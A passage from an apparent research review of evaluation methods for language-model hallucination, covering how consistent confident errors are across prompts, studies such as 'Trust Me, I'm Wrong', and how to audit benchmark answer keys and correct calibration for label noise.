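Even so, the errors recur more than they would if they fell on questions at random. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in about 37 per cent of all its GPQA results (0.77 × 0.48). If those errors had been spread at random, it would have been confidently wrong on about 15 per cent of the questions for every runner and on 63 per cent for at least one. The actual figures were 28 and 50 per cent, so the errors were concentrated on certain questions. On about 22 per cent of the questions, though, a confident error appeared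 with one runner's prompt and not with another's.

The runners' prompts may have been more alike than those of 53 strangers, since they took the same course and could share code. The records also don't identify the version of each model, so some differences between runners may reflect an update by OpenAI. Ding checked this by testing a known version of GPT-4.1, from April 2025, on 48 GPQA questions, with one fixed prompt and 20 answers per question. The model again had an average self-consistency of 0.89, and its majority answer was right on only 48 per cent of the questions. This makes an unrecorded update a less likely explanation for the overconfidence, but it doesn't test whether the same wrong answers return under different prompts.

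On AIME, GPT-4.1's average self-consistency was 0.46. Its confident errors there often had no consistent wrong number, and many responses had no readable answer. Part of the difference from GPQA comes from the answer format. GPQA questions have four options, so even random guessing produces agreement of at least 25 per cent, whereas a model guessing among a thousand numbers will rarely repeat one. Factual questions with free-form answers also allow many wrong answers, so GPQA results probably overstate how often a false name or date would recur.

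Asking mini to work through each problem before answering also reduced the share of its high-agreement GPQA results that were wrong, from 39 to 28 per cent. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for direct answers. Models that reason by default might repeat fewer errors, but Ding didn't test any in the main study.

GPQA's answer key isn't perfect either. On at least one question, the models consistently gave an answer that differed from the key but that Ding thought might be right. Ding therefore advises against attributing every recurring error to the model.

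### Shuffling the answer options

Agreement on a multiple-choice question can also come from the order of the options. A model that tends to choose C when unsure will choose C in nearly every sample, so its answer will look stable to everyone who runs the test. Ganesh and colleagues saw many answers change when they reordered the options in medical questions. Ding ran a similar check on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter. Mini and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders, and Ding tracked where the correct option moved.

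GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order of the options for 56 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent for mini. Both models chose D only about 15 or 16 per cent of the time, instead of the 25 per cent expected if position made no difference, and this continued after shuffling. So part of the apparent confidence in an answer came from a tendency to choose or avoid certain positions.

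Majority accuracy also fell, from 50 to 29 per cent for mini and from 46 to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1. A fixed bias against D can't easily explain the fall, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters from the start. The training data may have included some of the questions with their options in the original order. But with only 48 questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the fall could be due to chance.

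The stability figures cover right and wrong answers together, so they don't give the share of GPT-4.1's recurring errors that shuffling the options would remove. But they make it likely that the 28 per cent includes some errors caused by the order of the options. Questions without options avoid this problem. Both of Ding's benchmarks also require reasoning, so a recurring error may come from a repeated mistake in reasoning rather than from a false or missing fact.

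### How CHOKE errors are found

The most direct test on short factual answers is Simhi and colleagues' *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They looked for cases in which a model first gives the answer in the key and then, after the prompt changes, gives a different answer with high certainty. They call these CHOKE errors, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, plus a 27-billion-parameter Gemma in some tests. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

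The procedure started with about 70,000 questions and a plain prompt with three worked examples. A question passed the knowledge filter if the greedy answer and all five samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, matched the key. The filter is looser than it looks, because the low temperature favours the most probable answer. Suppose the keyed answer has probability 0.7 and one rival has 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.84 and 0.16, and all five samples match the key about 43 per cent of the time. The model may therefore have given a wrong answer substantial probability on some of the facts counted as "known".

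Simhi and colleagues then asked each model up to 20,000 of its known questions again, after one of two preambles and with a single worked example. The "child" preamble is the plea for help with a school project. The "Alice-Bob" preamble describes two students taking a general knowledge test. Alice, the smarter student, asks the questions. Bob will "try his best", but they need only two right answers out of four to pass, and a guess is better than no answer. The researchers included spelling mistakes in this text to provoke errors.

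The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if its first ten tokens did not contain the exact keyed answer. They found that this rule also caught correct answers that were worded differently, especially from the instruction-tuned models, so they removed doubtful cases. They dropped answers that began with a negation, contained a listed synonym of the keyed answer, shared more than half of its word stems or differed from it by only a few letters. This removed 10 to 45 per cent of the apparent hallucinations. Of the known questions left, 2 to 20 per cent had a hallucination, depending on the model, question set and preamble.

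The last step was to decide which hallucinations were certain. For certainty scores $C(H_i)$ of the hallucinations and $C(F_j)$ of the correct answers, the threshold is

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left( \sum_i \mathbb{1}[C(H_i) > t] + \sum_j \mathbb{1}[C(F_j) < t] \right)$$

The threshold is the value that misclassifies the fewest answers when every answer above it counts as correct and every answer below it counts as a hallucination. Correct answers greatly outnumbered hallucinations, and using all of them would have lowered the threshold, so the researchers used equal numbers of each. This made the test stricter. In the main results, 10 to 40 per cent of hallucinations were still above the threshold.

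The number of hallucinations that count as certain also depends on the sampling temperature when certainty means low semantic entropy. The researchers normally sampled at a temperature of 1 for this measure. When they lowered it to 0.5, more of Mistral's hallucinations counted as certain, because the samples varied less.

### Measuring the overlap between two preambles

If certain hallucinations were noise, different questions should produce them after each preamble. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity:

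$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a model hallucinates with certainty on questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 after the child preamble and on questions 4, 5, 6 and 7 after the Alice-Bob preamble. The two sets share two of the seven questions that appear in either set, so their Jaccard similarity $J$ is 2/7, or 29 per cent. The share of errors that recur is higher. Two of the five errors after the child preamble, or 40 per cent, also occur after the Alice-Bob preamble. For two sets of equal size, the share that recurs is $2J/(1+J)$.

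Some overlap would occur by chance. To estimate it, the researchers drew 10,000 random subsets of the hallucinations, matching the sizes of the sets of certain hallucinations, and calculated the similarity each time. Suppose a model makes 100 hallucinations after each preamble, 50 questions appear on both lists, and 20 hallucinations on each list are certain. If certainty were spread at random over the hallucinations, each of the 50 shared questions would have a 20 per cent chance of being certain on each list. On average, $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 2$ would be certain on both, for a similarity of 2/38, or about 5 per cent. If the two lists instead share nine certain hallucinations, the similarity is 9/31, or 29 per cent, which random subsets would almost never reach.

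The real results were much like this example. For the base Llama model on TriviaQA, with first-token probability as the measure, the overlap was 27.4 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent by chance. Across six models, two question sets and three measures of certainty, the overlap ranged from 7.1 to 36.5 per cent, and the chance values ranged from 1.8 to 12.7 per cent. The lowest overlap was for Llama on Natural Questions with semantic entropy, where the chance value was 3.0 per cent. Every difference from chance was statistically significant (p < 0.0007 for semantic entropy and p < 0.0001 for the other measures).

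Random assignment of certainty is therefore a very poor explanation. But the overlap, though significant, isn't always large. If both preambles had produced the same number of certain hallucinations, about 43 per cent of Llama's on TriviaQA would have recurred as certain hallucinations after the other preamble. The share would be 53 per cent in the strongest result, for the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, and 13 per cent in the weakest. In most of the comparisons, more than half of the certain hallucinations after one preamble were uncertain or absent after the other.

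The semantic entropy results are the strictest test of stability because they combine new samples with new prompts. An answer counts as certain only if most of ten samples share a meaning, and it counts toward the overlap only if this holds after both preambles. The overlap was 7 to 17 per cent for the base models and 15 to 27 per cent for the instruction-tuned ones. Measurement error may have lowered these figures, since ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy.

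The sets being compared list only the questions the model got confidently wrong, without its answers. If a model confidently named Molly Parker after one preamble and a different wrong actress after the other, the question would count toward the overlap just as if the model had named Parker both times. Most confident errors on the same question are probably the same error, but the similarity scores don't measure this.

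### Confidence that carries over from one prompt to another

Hallucinations in general also recurred across the two preambles, with an overlap of 30 to 50 per cent depending on the model and question set. On about 17,800 known TriviaQA questions, Llama hallucinated on 643 after the child preamble and 687 after the Alice-Bob preamble. If the errors had been independent, about 25 questions would have been on both lists, an overlap of 2 per cent. So some questions are prone to error after either preamble, whether or not the model is certain.

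This raises a possible objection to the permutation test. Certain hallucinations might overlap more than random ones simply because they are more likely to be wrong after both preambles, and not because the certainty itself persists. Simhi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on only the questions that a model got wrong after both. They also compared the most certain hallucinations with equally large sets of the least certain ones. The table gives examples from both analyses, with first-token probability as the measure of certainty and all values in per cent:

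| Model and question set | Chance | Least certain | Most certain | Chance, wrong after both | Most certain, wrong after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 3.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 7.4 | 47.2 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 12.5 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 5.7 | 23.4 | 26.5 | 13.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama tuned, Natural Questions | 7.3 | 9.5 | 18.1 | 22.4 | 34.4 |
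| Mistral tuned, TriviaQA | 8.0 | 14.4 | 36.5 | 15.4 | 57.2 |

In the restricted test, which answers the objection, models that were wrong after both preambles and certain after one were certain after the other much more often than expected by chance. This held for all six models on both question sets. It also held when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, with overlap ranging from 16 to 44 per cent.

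The comparison with the least certain hallucinations weakens a separate claim that certain hallucinations are a distinct kind of error. For the base models, the least certain hallucinations overlapped nearly as much as the most certain. Gemma's overlap on Natural Questions was 23.4 per cent for the least certain and 26.5 per cent for the most certain, both far above the 5.7 per cent expected by chance. A model that is unsure of a question after one preamble tends to be unsure of it after the other, and the same is true when it is sure, so confidence depends largely on the question. The instruction-tuned models support the claim better, because their most certain hallucinations overlapped about twice as much as their least certain ones.

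Confidence may stay stable partly because of short first tokens, which may have little to do with what the model knows. Simhi and colleagues found that hallucinations produced with high certainty began with shorter tokens than uncertain ones. A short token can begin many different answers, and its probability is the total for all of them. If a model divides its probability between two names that begin with the same few letters, the first token can have a high probability after any preamble even though neither name does. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it compares whole answers. The overlap on that measure was above chance but usually smaller, so short tokens could explain some of the overlap on the other two measures, but not all of it.

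### How far the result extends to other prompts

Both preambles are about students, and the researchers designed the child preamble to resemble the Alice-Bob one without the spelling mistakes. A wrong answer that recurs under both is therefore weaker evidence than one that recurs under two unrelated preambles. The Alice-Bob preamble also describes Bob as the weaker student, who needs only half marks, and the model has to supply his answers, so some wrong answers may be accurate imitations of Bob. These would count as errors on the benchmark, but they wouldn't show how the model answers someone who simply wants to know.

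The child preamble also produced many certain hallucinations, although it doesn't encourage them. Simhi and colleagues reworded the preamble and found similar certainty for Mistral on Natural Questions. In *HACK*, they found the same recurrence with a wider range of prompts.

The overlap figures above come from the first version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, dated February 2025. In November 2025 Simhi and colleagues published a revised version with the subtitle *LLMs Hallucinate with Certainty Despite Knowing the Answer*. Its abstract repeats the finding that CHOKE errors are consistent across prompts, and adds a method that uses the model's internal activations to reduce them. It describes the prompt change that causes these errors as "seemingly trivial".

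The study's knowledge filter limits CHOKE errors to those that the model seldom or never makes when someone asks the question plainly. A fully systematic error would also appear under the plain prompt, so CHOKE errors are better described as predictable failures under certain prompts. They are not random, but a user might avoid many of them by leaving out the preamble. The study deliberately excludes facts that a model gets wrong under every prompt, and repeated asking can't distinguish those errors from a wrong answer key.

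### What the knowledge filter does about wrong keys

The same filter gives the CHOKE study an advantage over the other tests of consistency, because it keeps out most questions with wrong keys. Suppose that 3 per cent of keys are wrong, and that a model passes the filter on half of the questions with right keys but only a tenth of those with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is then

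$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.1}{0.03 \times 0.1 + 0.97 \times 0.5} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 per cent. Even these do harm only if the model switches from the false answer to the true one after a preamble.

The filter is much less effective against questions with more than one defensible answer, such as the one about *Lost in Space*. The study then selects the questions on which the answer changed, which raises the share of ambiguous questions again. If only 1 per cent of the 17,800 TriviaQA questions Llama knew have two good answers, and a preamble makes the model switch answers on half of them, 89 of the 643 hallucinations, or 14 per cent, would be false alarms.

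Exact matching adds to the problem because it can mark correct answers wrong. The synonym list and other clean-up rules did not catch "species richness" as an alternative to "biodiversity", and they can't catch a correct answer that comes after more than ten tokens of introduction. A preamble about a school project could easily lead a model to use a fuller or more technical term than a plain question would. If both preambles have this effect, the model will give the same valid variant twice, with high certainty each time, and the study will count it as a recurring hallucination.

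The permutation test can't detect correct answers mislabeled as hallucinations. It compares the observed overlap with random choices from the same list of hallucinations, so any correct answers on the list stay there in all 10,000 draws. The restricted analysis is even more exposed to this error, because it always keeps a question if the matching rule rejects a variant of the correct answer after both preambles. *HACK* has the same weakness, since it treats any answer that differs from the key as a hallucination.

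## Whether the answer keys survive an independent check

A study that counts every answer that differs from the key as an error needs separate evidence that the key is right. To check their keys, Huang and colleagues had people review a sample of the confident errors they had counted.

### The audit of 500 confident errors

The sample had 500 confident errors, 100 from each of five model families. Two annotators with graduate training in language processing independently put each answer into one of four categories:

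| Category | Example | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine factual error | Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* | 493 | 98.6% |
| Right place, wrong level of detail | Woodstock, instead of Blenheim Palace, as Churchill's birthplace | 3 | 0.6% |
| Valid name missing from the accepted aliases | Khalil Gibran for Kahlil Gibran | 2 | 0.4% |
| Fault in extracting the answer | A name of several words cut short | 2 | 0.4% |

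The last three categories hold seven artefacts, or 1.4 per cent of the sample. For a share $\hat p$ this small, the Wilson interval is a suitable measure of uncertainty:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.014$, $n = 500$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.9 per cent. This accounts for sampling error, but not for faults that the annotators could not have noticed.

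The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.942. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, which is about 97 per cent here because nearly every answer fell into one category. A kappa of 0.942 therefore means the annotators disagreed on only about one answer in 500. They applied the categories consistently, but they worked from the same key, so their agreement can't show that the key was right.

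### How the alias rule marks answers

The software makes few marking errors because it matches answers carefully. It takes the first line of the answer, removes filler such as "Sure, the answer is", and strips quotation marks, articles and final full stops. It then looks up the person or thing in the answer key on Wikidata and collects every recorded alias, abbreviation, translation and spelling in another script. An answer counts as correct if one of these names appears in it as a whole word or phrase.

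This procedure does not check whether Wikidata's facts are correct, so if Wikidata lists the wrong author for a book, the software collects every spelling of the wrong author's name. Like PopQA's own string rule, it also accepts an answer that gives both the right name and a wrong one. The audit could not find such cases because it covered only answers that the rule had marked wrong.

### What the annotators could detect

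Huang and colleagues call the audit double-blind, but the annotators were blind only to which model had produced each answer. They saw the question, the official answer with its aliases, the model's full response, the extracted answer and the model's confidence. The audit's stated purpose was to rule out three marking faults: faulty string matching, missing aliases and truncated text. None of its four categories covers a false or outdated answer key, and the protocol doesn't mention searching outside sources.

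The audit is therefore strong evidence against grader error but weak evidence against key error. Annotators who trusted the keys would have called nearly all the answers genuine errors whether every key was right or a tenth were false.

Annotators can recognise a false key from their own knowledge when the fact is famous. The paper prints eight examples of confident errors, and none of their keys is false. For instance, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, but the capital is Regina. One key is too narrow, however. It places the Battle of Waterloo in Belgium, but in 1815 the battlefield belonged to the United Kingdom of the Netherlands. The model answered France, which is wrong either way, but the rule would also have rejected "the Netherlands".

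Most of the confident errors concern less famous facts. In the paper, the PopQA question set accounts for 72 to 76 per cent of the tuned models' confident errors. Within PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had 10 to 10,000 views a month. Few annotators would know such facts without looking them up.

Another experiment in the paper seems to support the keys but has a similar limit. Huang and colleagues gave a Mistral model reference evidence for questions on which it had made confident errors. With the evidence, the model gave the keyed answer to 866 questions and still missed 407. For PopQA, however, the evidence came from Wikidata, the source of the keys, so a model that copied a false fact from it would have counted as corrected.

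Other recent audits also assume that the answer keys are correct, sometimes explicitly. *MisleadQA* (2026) describes an audit in which six annotators saw the keyed answer and assumed that the source facts were correct. This was reasonable because their task was to check whether the researchers had edited the accompanying texts as intended, but it leaves the keys untested.

### How to audit an answer key

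An audit of the keys should start with a random sample of confident errors, mixed with questions on which the benchmark marked the model right. These controls stop reviewers from assuming that every item is suspect, and show how often keys are wrong in general. The small TriviaQA check in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* included such questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) used a less laborious method on three statistics exams, reviewing only the multiple-choice questions on which at most one of 15 models matched the key. The review found two wrong keys among one exam's 25 multiple-choice questions, but it would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched.

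The first reviewer should answer each question without seeing the key or the model's answer. The reviewer should then compare those two answers, unlabelled and in random order, and say whether the first, the second, both or neither is right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), five workers made a similar choice for each suspect item between the existing label, an algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the existing label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it. In many of those datasets the workers could judge from a picture, but a reviewer of factual questions has to find a record of the answer.

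The record used to check an answer key must not come from the same source as the key. For PopQA, this rules out Wikidata, and Wikipedia is a poor substitute because the two share material. Official registers, specialist reference works and reports from the time are better. Several websites that copied the same page should count as one source.

Reviewers also need verdicts beyond "right" and "wrong", such as "outdated". *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) gives examples from WebQSP, a set of questions about a structured database. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" the key was 2005, which is wrong because it isn't a place. For "Who is the president of Peru now?" the key was Ollanta Humala, which is outdated because he left office in 2016, so a newer model could correctly give a different answer.

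An independent check can find more ambiguous keys than wrong ones. *RePOPE* (2025) re-labelled a benchmark of questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Of the "yes" keys, 9.3 per cent were wrong and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous. Without an "ambiguous" option, the reviewers would have had to count these keys as either right or wrong.

Ambiguity needs a clear definition, though. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes a manual repair of AmbigQA, a set of questions labelled with their possible readings. AmbigQA treated a question about when and where the Winter Olympics began as ambiguous, although it is just two questions in one. The repair also revealed missing readings and false answers.

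If the first reviewer rejects a key, a second should look for the best evidence that the key is right, because the first may be mistaken. When OpenAI checked SimpleQA, half of the disagreements with the key came from mistakes in the check. A third person can settle the cases where the two reviewers still disagree.

The auditors should also measure how well their own procedure works. They can plant some questions with deliberately false keys and others with keys known to be right. If reviewers reject a share $d$ of the planted false keys and a share $a$ of the sound ones, and they reject a share $F$ of the keys in the sample, the estimated share of wrong keys is

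$$e = \frac{F-a}{d-a}$$

Suppose that reviewers reject 80 per cent of the planted false keys, 1 per cent of the sound ones and 5 per cent of the sample. The estimated share of false keys in the sample is then $0.04/0.79$, or about 5.1 per cent. If reviewers reject false and sound keys at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the audit gives no information about the keys. With planted questions, Huang and colleagues could have measured how close their reviewers' two rejection rates were.

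### Published checks of the three question sets

No published audit of TriviaQA, PopQA or Natural Questions appears to meet all of these conditions. SimpleQA Verified and the expert re-grading of physics questions checked answer keys more closely, but for other questions.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) came closest to a sound audit in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They took 301 random questions from the Natural Questions test set and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers, who could search the web, judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was in the key. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6 per cent), mostly for questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date or asked for a list. A third person settled the disagreements.

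The reviewers accepted 493 answers that the automatic rule had rejected. With their judgements, the measured accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answering without examples rose from 12.6 to 71.4 per cent. More than half of the rejected answers expressed the key's meaning in different words, so faulty matching caused much of the problem. Kamalloo and colleagues dealt with the rest by adding accepted answers to the key, which fills gaps in the key but does not remove false answers from it.

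The reviewers could also mark answers only as correct or incorrect, which is a problem when a question is ambiguous. The paper's example of a convincing false answer is one such case. Asked "who won the oscar for best actor in 1975?", InstructGPT answered Jack Nicholson. The paper calls this wrong because Nicholson won in 1976. But he won for a film released in 1975, and many lists of winners go by the year of the film. Art Carney received the award presented in 1975, so either name is defensible.

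Other checks of Natural Questions suggest that incomplete and outdated keys are more common than plainly false ones. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) examined 100 questions, 51 of which a model had apparently failed. The researchers attributed 29 of these failures to the data, because 13 questions depended on an unstated date and 16 keys were incomplete. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), the organisers sampled answers that human raters had accepted even though they didn't match the key. The key was incorrect for 2 per cent of the questions with answers rated "definitely correct" and 6 per cent of those with answers rated "possibly correct". The organisers also found that some systems' false answers came from errors in Wikipedia itself, which is another reason to check a second source.

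A mismatch with the key is not, on its own, good evidence that the key is false. *SituatedQA* (2021) collected new answers to Natural Questions and compared those that covered the period when the original keys were written with those keys. Only about 40 per cent matched exactly, but of the 50 mismatches it examined, it attributed 12 per cent to annotation errors.

The published reviews of TriviaQA mostly test whether answers were marked correctly against the key. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), which covers 2,000 TriviaQA questions as well as Natural Questions, removed questions whose answers change over time and some with obviously wrong keys. It kept other keys that were known to contain factual errors and marked answers against them. That is acceptable in a test of graders, but the resulting labels can't show whether a model's confident answer was false. The hand-checked TriviaQA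 labels in *ECUAS$_n$* likewise correct mistakes in matching answers to the key.

PopQA's keys depend on Wikidata, so they may have the same kinds of problems as other questions drawn from Wikidata. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a check of 557 such questions about obscure facts. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017. Wikidata also credited Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it, and still listed Roku in a city the company had left in 2019. Some questions had no single answer, such as "In what year was Putnam founded?", which doesn't specify which Putnam. Others concerned disputed territory, such as a cape in Crimea.

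Reliability also varied with the kind of fact. Every river mouth the researchers checked on the web was right, but results were mixed for what a place or thing was named after. PopQA has its own 16 kinds of fact, so we can't infer its error rate from these results.

PopQA avoids one serious fault of other database questions. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) describes a benchmark that kept only one answer even when its database supported several. Of 406 apparent errors on the benchmark's simple questions, 371 were correct answers missing from the key. PopQA accepts every answer that Wikidata lists. However, the other benchmark's missing answers were in its own database, where a check could find them. The same check of PopQA against Wikidata would not reveal where Wikidata is wrong.

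### Testing a finding with random label flips

When nobody has audited the answer keys, researchers sometimes ask how a result would change if more labels were wrong. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, a study of whether models can judge their own work. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and stated its confidence. The labels came from a majority vote of three other language models on which solution was better, not from an answer key.

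Woo and colleagues scored the models by how many categories of question they judged both accurately and with well-calibrated confidence. They then flipped each label independently with a probability of 10, 20 or 30 per cent, repeated this five times at each level and recalculated the scores. They report the results for two models at two of these levels:

| Labels flipped | s1.1-7B | JiuZhang3.0-7B |
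|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.103 | 0.019 |
| 30% | 0.059 | 0.023 |

JiuZhang's score stayed near zero, and Woo and colleagues conclude that label noise doesn't explain the low scores. The flips alone don't establish this, because the original labels already contained some noise and the test measured only the effect of adding more. If noise had already pushed a score close to zero, extra noise would leave it there. The score of s1.1-7B, which started higher, dropped by 58 per cent. At the 30 per cent level, the gap between the two models was smaller than the variation between repeats for s1.1-7B.

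Removing doubtful labels is a better test. When Woo and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three judges agreed, s1.1-7B's score rose from 0.142 to 0.996, but JiuZhang's rose only from 0.019 to 0.047. Label noise is therefore a less likely explanation for JiuZhang's low score, though it seems to have hidden most of s1.1-7B's ability. The unanimous cases may also have been easier.

### Why random flips do not behave like key errors

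Independent flips have a simple effect on a difference between two groups of questions. If the benchmark marks a share $r$ of a group's answers wrong, and each mark flips with probability $f$, the new share is on average

$$r' = r(1-f) + (1-r)f = f + (1-2f)\,r$$

The difference between two groups therefore shrinks to $1-2f$ times its original size. A flip rate below 50 per cent can weaken a real difference but, on average, can't create one. Errors in the answer key can create a difference if they are more common in one group than in the other.

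Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers about well-known facts and 1,000 about obscure ones, and 950 in each group are correct. If 1 per cent of the answer keys are wrong for the well-known facts and 15 per cent for the obscure ones, the benchmark marks about 60 answers wrong in the first group and 193 in the second. The model seems to make about three times as many confident errors about obscure facts, although its true error rate is the same for both groups.

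A researcher might test this result by flipping 30 per cent of the marks at random. The gap would shrink from about 13 percentage points to 5, which is still around two and a half standard errors. The result would therefore seem robust to heavy noise, even though wrong answer keys had produced the entire gap.

Audits show that real label noise is uneven in this way. *RePOPE* reports errors in 9.3 per cent of the "yes" keys but only 1.7 per cent of the "no" keys. *DRBENCHER* (2026) reports that outdated or incorrect database entries were the most common fault in a set of automatically generated questions, concentrated in company filings, where the figures change every quarter. A more realistic test would flip more labels for obscure, disputed or changeable facts, but the flip rates would still be guesses unless an audit had measured them.

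Random flips also do not persist as an error in the answer key does. If they change from one repeat to the next, averaging the repeats removes much of their effect.

### Correcting calibration for known error rates

If the error rates of the labels are known, it is possible to correct a calibration estimate directly. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, developed a method for predictions with two possible outcomes, which fits answers that are either right or wrong. Let $A$ be 1 if the benchmark marks an answer right and 0 if it marks it wrong. Let $a$ be the probability that a wrong answer gets a right mark, and $b$ the probability that a right answer does. The corrected mark is

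$$U = \frac{A-a}{b-a}$$

A single corrected mark $U$ is not very informative and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but the average of many corrected marks estimates the true accuracy. The formula has the same form as the correction for imperfect reviewers. To estimate calibration error, the method compares the average $U$ in each confidence bin with the average confidence in that bin.

Suppose a group of answers has an average confidence of 0.97 and the benchmark marks 90 per cent of them right. If 3 per cent of the keys are wrong and the benchmark never marks a wrong answer right, then $a = 0$ and $b = 0.97$. The corrected accuracy is $0.90/0.97 \approx 0.928$, and the apparent overconfidence falls from 7 percentage points to about 4.

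The error rates are usually unknown, but Hanada and Futami show how to estimate them from three or more annotators, or from two annotators and two groups of predictions with different true accuracy. Their method requires the annotators' mistakes to be independent given the true answer and the model's score. Benchmark keys rarely meet this condition. For example, if three people look up a date in the same mistaken Wikipedia article, they will agree, and the method will count their agreement as evidence of reliability.

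The correction worked well when its assumptions held. Hanada and Futami adjusted models' confidence with and without the correction on four tables of real data with simulated label errors. For income data, the true calibration error was 6.6 per cent before adjustment. Adjusting to the uncorrected labels raised it to 9.2 per cent, while the best corrected method lowered it to 0.8 per cent. Penso (2025) takes a related approach in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis on medical images and other data. The method uses an estimate of how annotators confuse the classes to work out what calibration would be with clean labels.

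The correction assumes that $a$ and $b$ don't vary with the model's confidence, which is the main difficulty in applying it to confident errors. If wrong keys cluster on obscure facts, this assumption will probably fail, since models tend to be less sure of those facts. Suppose that 3 per cent of keys are wrong across the benchmark but only 1 per cent are wrong for the confident answers, and that 91 per cent of the confident answers are truly correct. The benchmark marks about 90 per cent of them right, and the correction raises this to 93 per cent, which makes the model look better calibrated than it is. If wrong keys were instead more common among confident answers, the correction would be too small.

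Researchers could largely solve this problem by measuring key errors separately for different kinds of fact and levels of confidence, then applying the formula to each group with its own rates. In the earlier example, the benchmark scores are 94.05 per cent for well-known facts and 80.75 per cent for obscure ones. Dividing these scores by 0.99 and 0.85 respectively removes the false difference and gives 95 per cent for both.

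## Whether agreement among models points to a wrong key or a shared mistake

Measuring key errors group by group takes a lot of checking by hand, so researchers often start with questions on which several models give the same answer and the key gives another. One question in PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts, is whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The index scores how well a patient manages daily tasks. The key is "yes", but all twelve models in *From Small to Large* answered "no". Their agreement could mean that the key is wrong or that they all made the same mistake.

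### The audit of 612 medical questions

The twelve models came from six providers and answered 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same wrong option. Some of the 107 had garbled options, and one referred to a figure that the dataset doesn't include.

The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys of these 107 questions. They added 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and 60 that all twelve had answered correctly, then shuffled the three groups together. The auditor saw each question with its options and key, but not its group or any model's answer. It chose its own answer before it rated the key. A second reviewer, with instructions to defend the published key, then re-examined every key that the auditor had flagged. A flag stood only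 if this reviewer rejected the key too, and 125 of 136 flags stood:

| Questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Wrong | Outdated | Another option equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On 94 questions, eight or more models had agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and 59 of those keys (63 per cent) stayed flagged. In 45 of those cases, the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

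The audit is good evidence that questions every model misses are often defective. Of these questions, 61 per cent stayed flagged, compared with only 13 per cent of those on which the leading models disagreed. But the reviewers called the key wrong for only 18 of the 65 that stayed flagged, and most of the others had more than one defensible answer. Agreement may also have added little to the fact that every model had failed. Of the 13 questions that all twelve models missed without converging on one answer, six (46 per cent) stayed flagged. With so few questions, the difference from the 63 per cent for questions on which the models did converge could be chance.

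The audit's main weakness is that the auditor was itself a model and may share the other models' mistakes. The 60 controls don't rule this out, because every model had matched the key on those questions. An auditor with the same beliefs would have approved all 60 keys whether or not it could recognise a bad one. A more useful control would be to plant questions that models get wrong but whose keys people have verified.

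Other studies suggest this is a real risk. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that judge which of two responses is better. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones was only 0.07. Ten of the twelve medical models have open weights, so the auditor may share fewer of their mistakes than the 0.42 correlation suggests, but the audit didn't measure this.

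Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers right whenever it had made the same mistake. In an audit, such shared mistakes would lead a model to reject correct keys. A model can also overlook wrong keys. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

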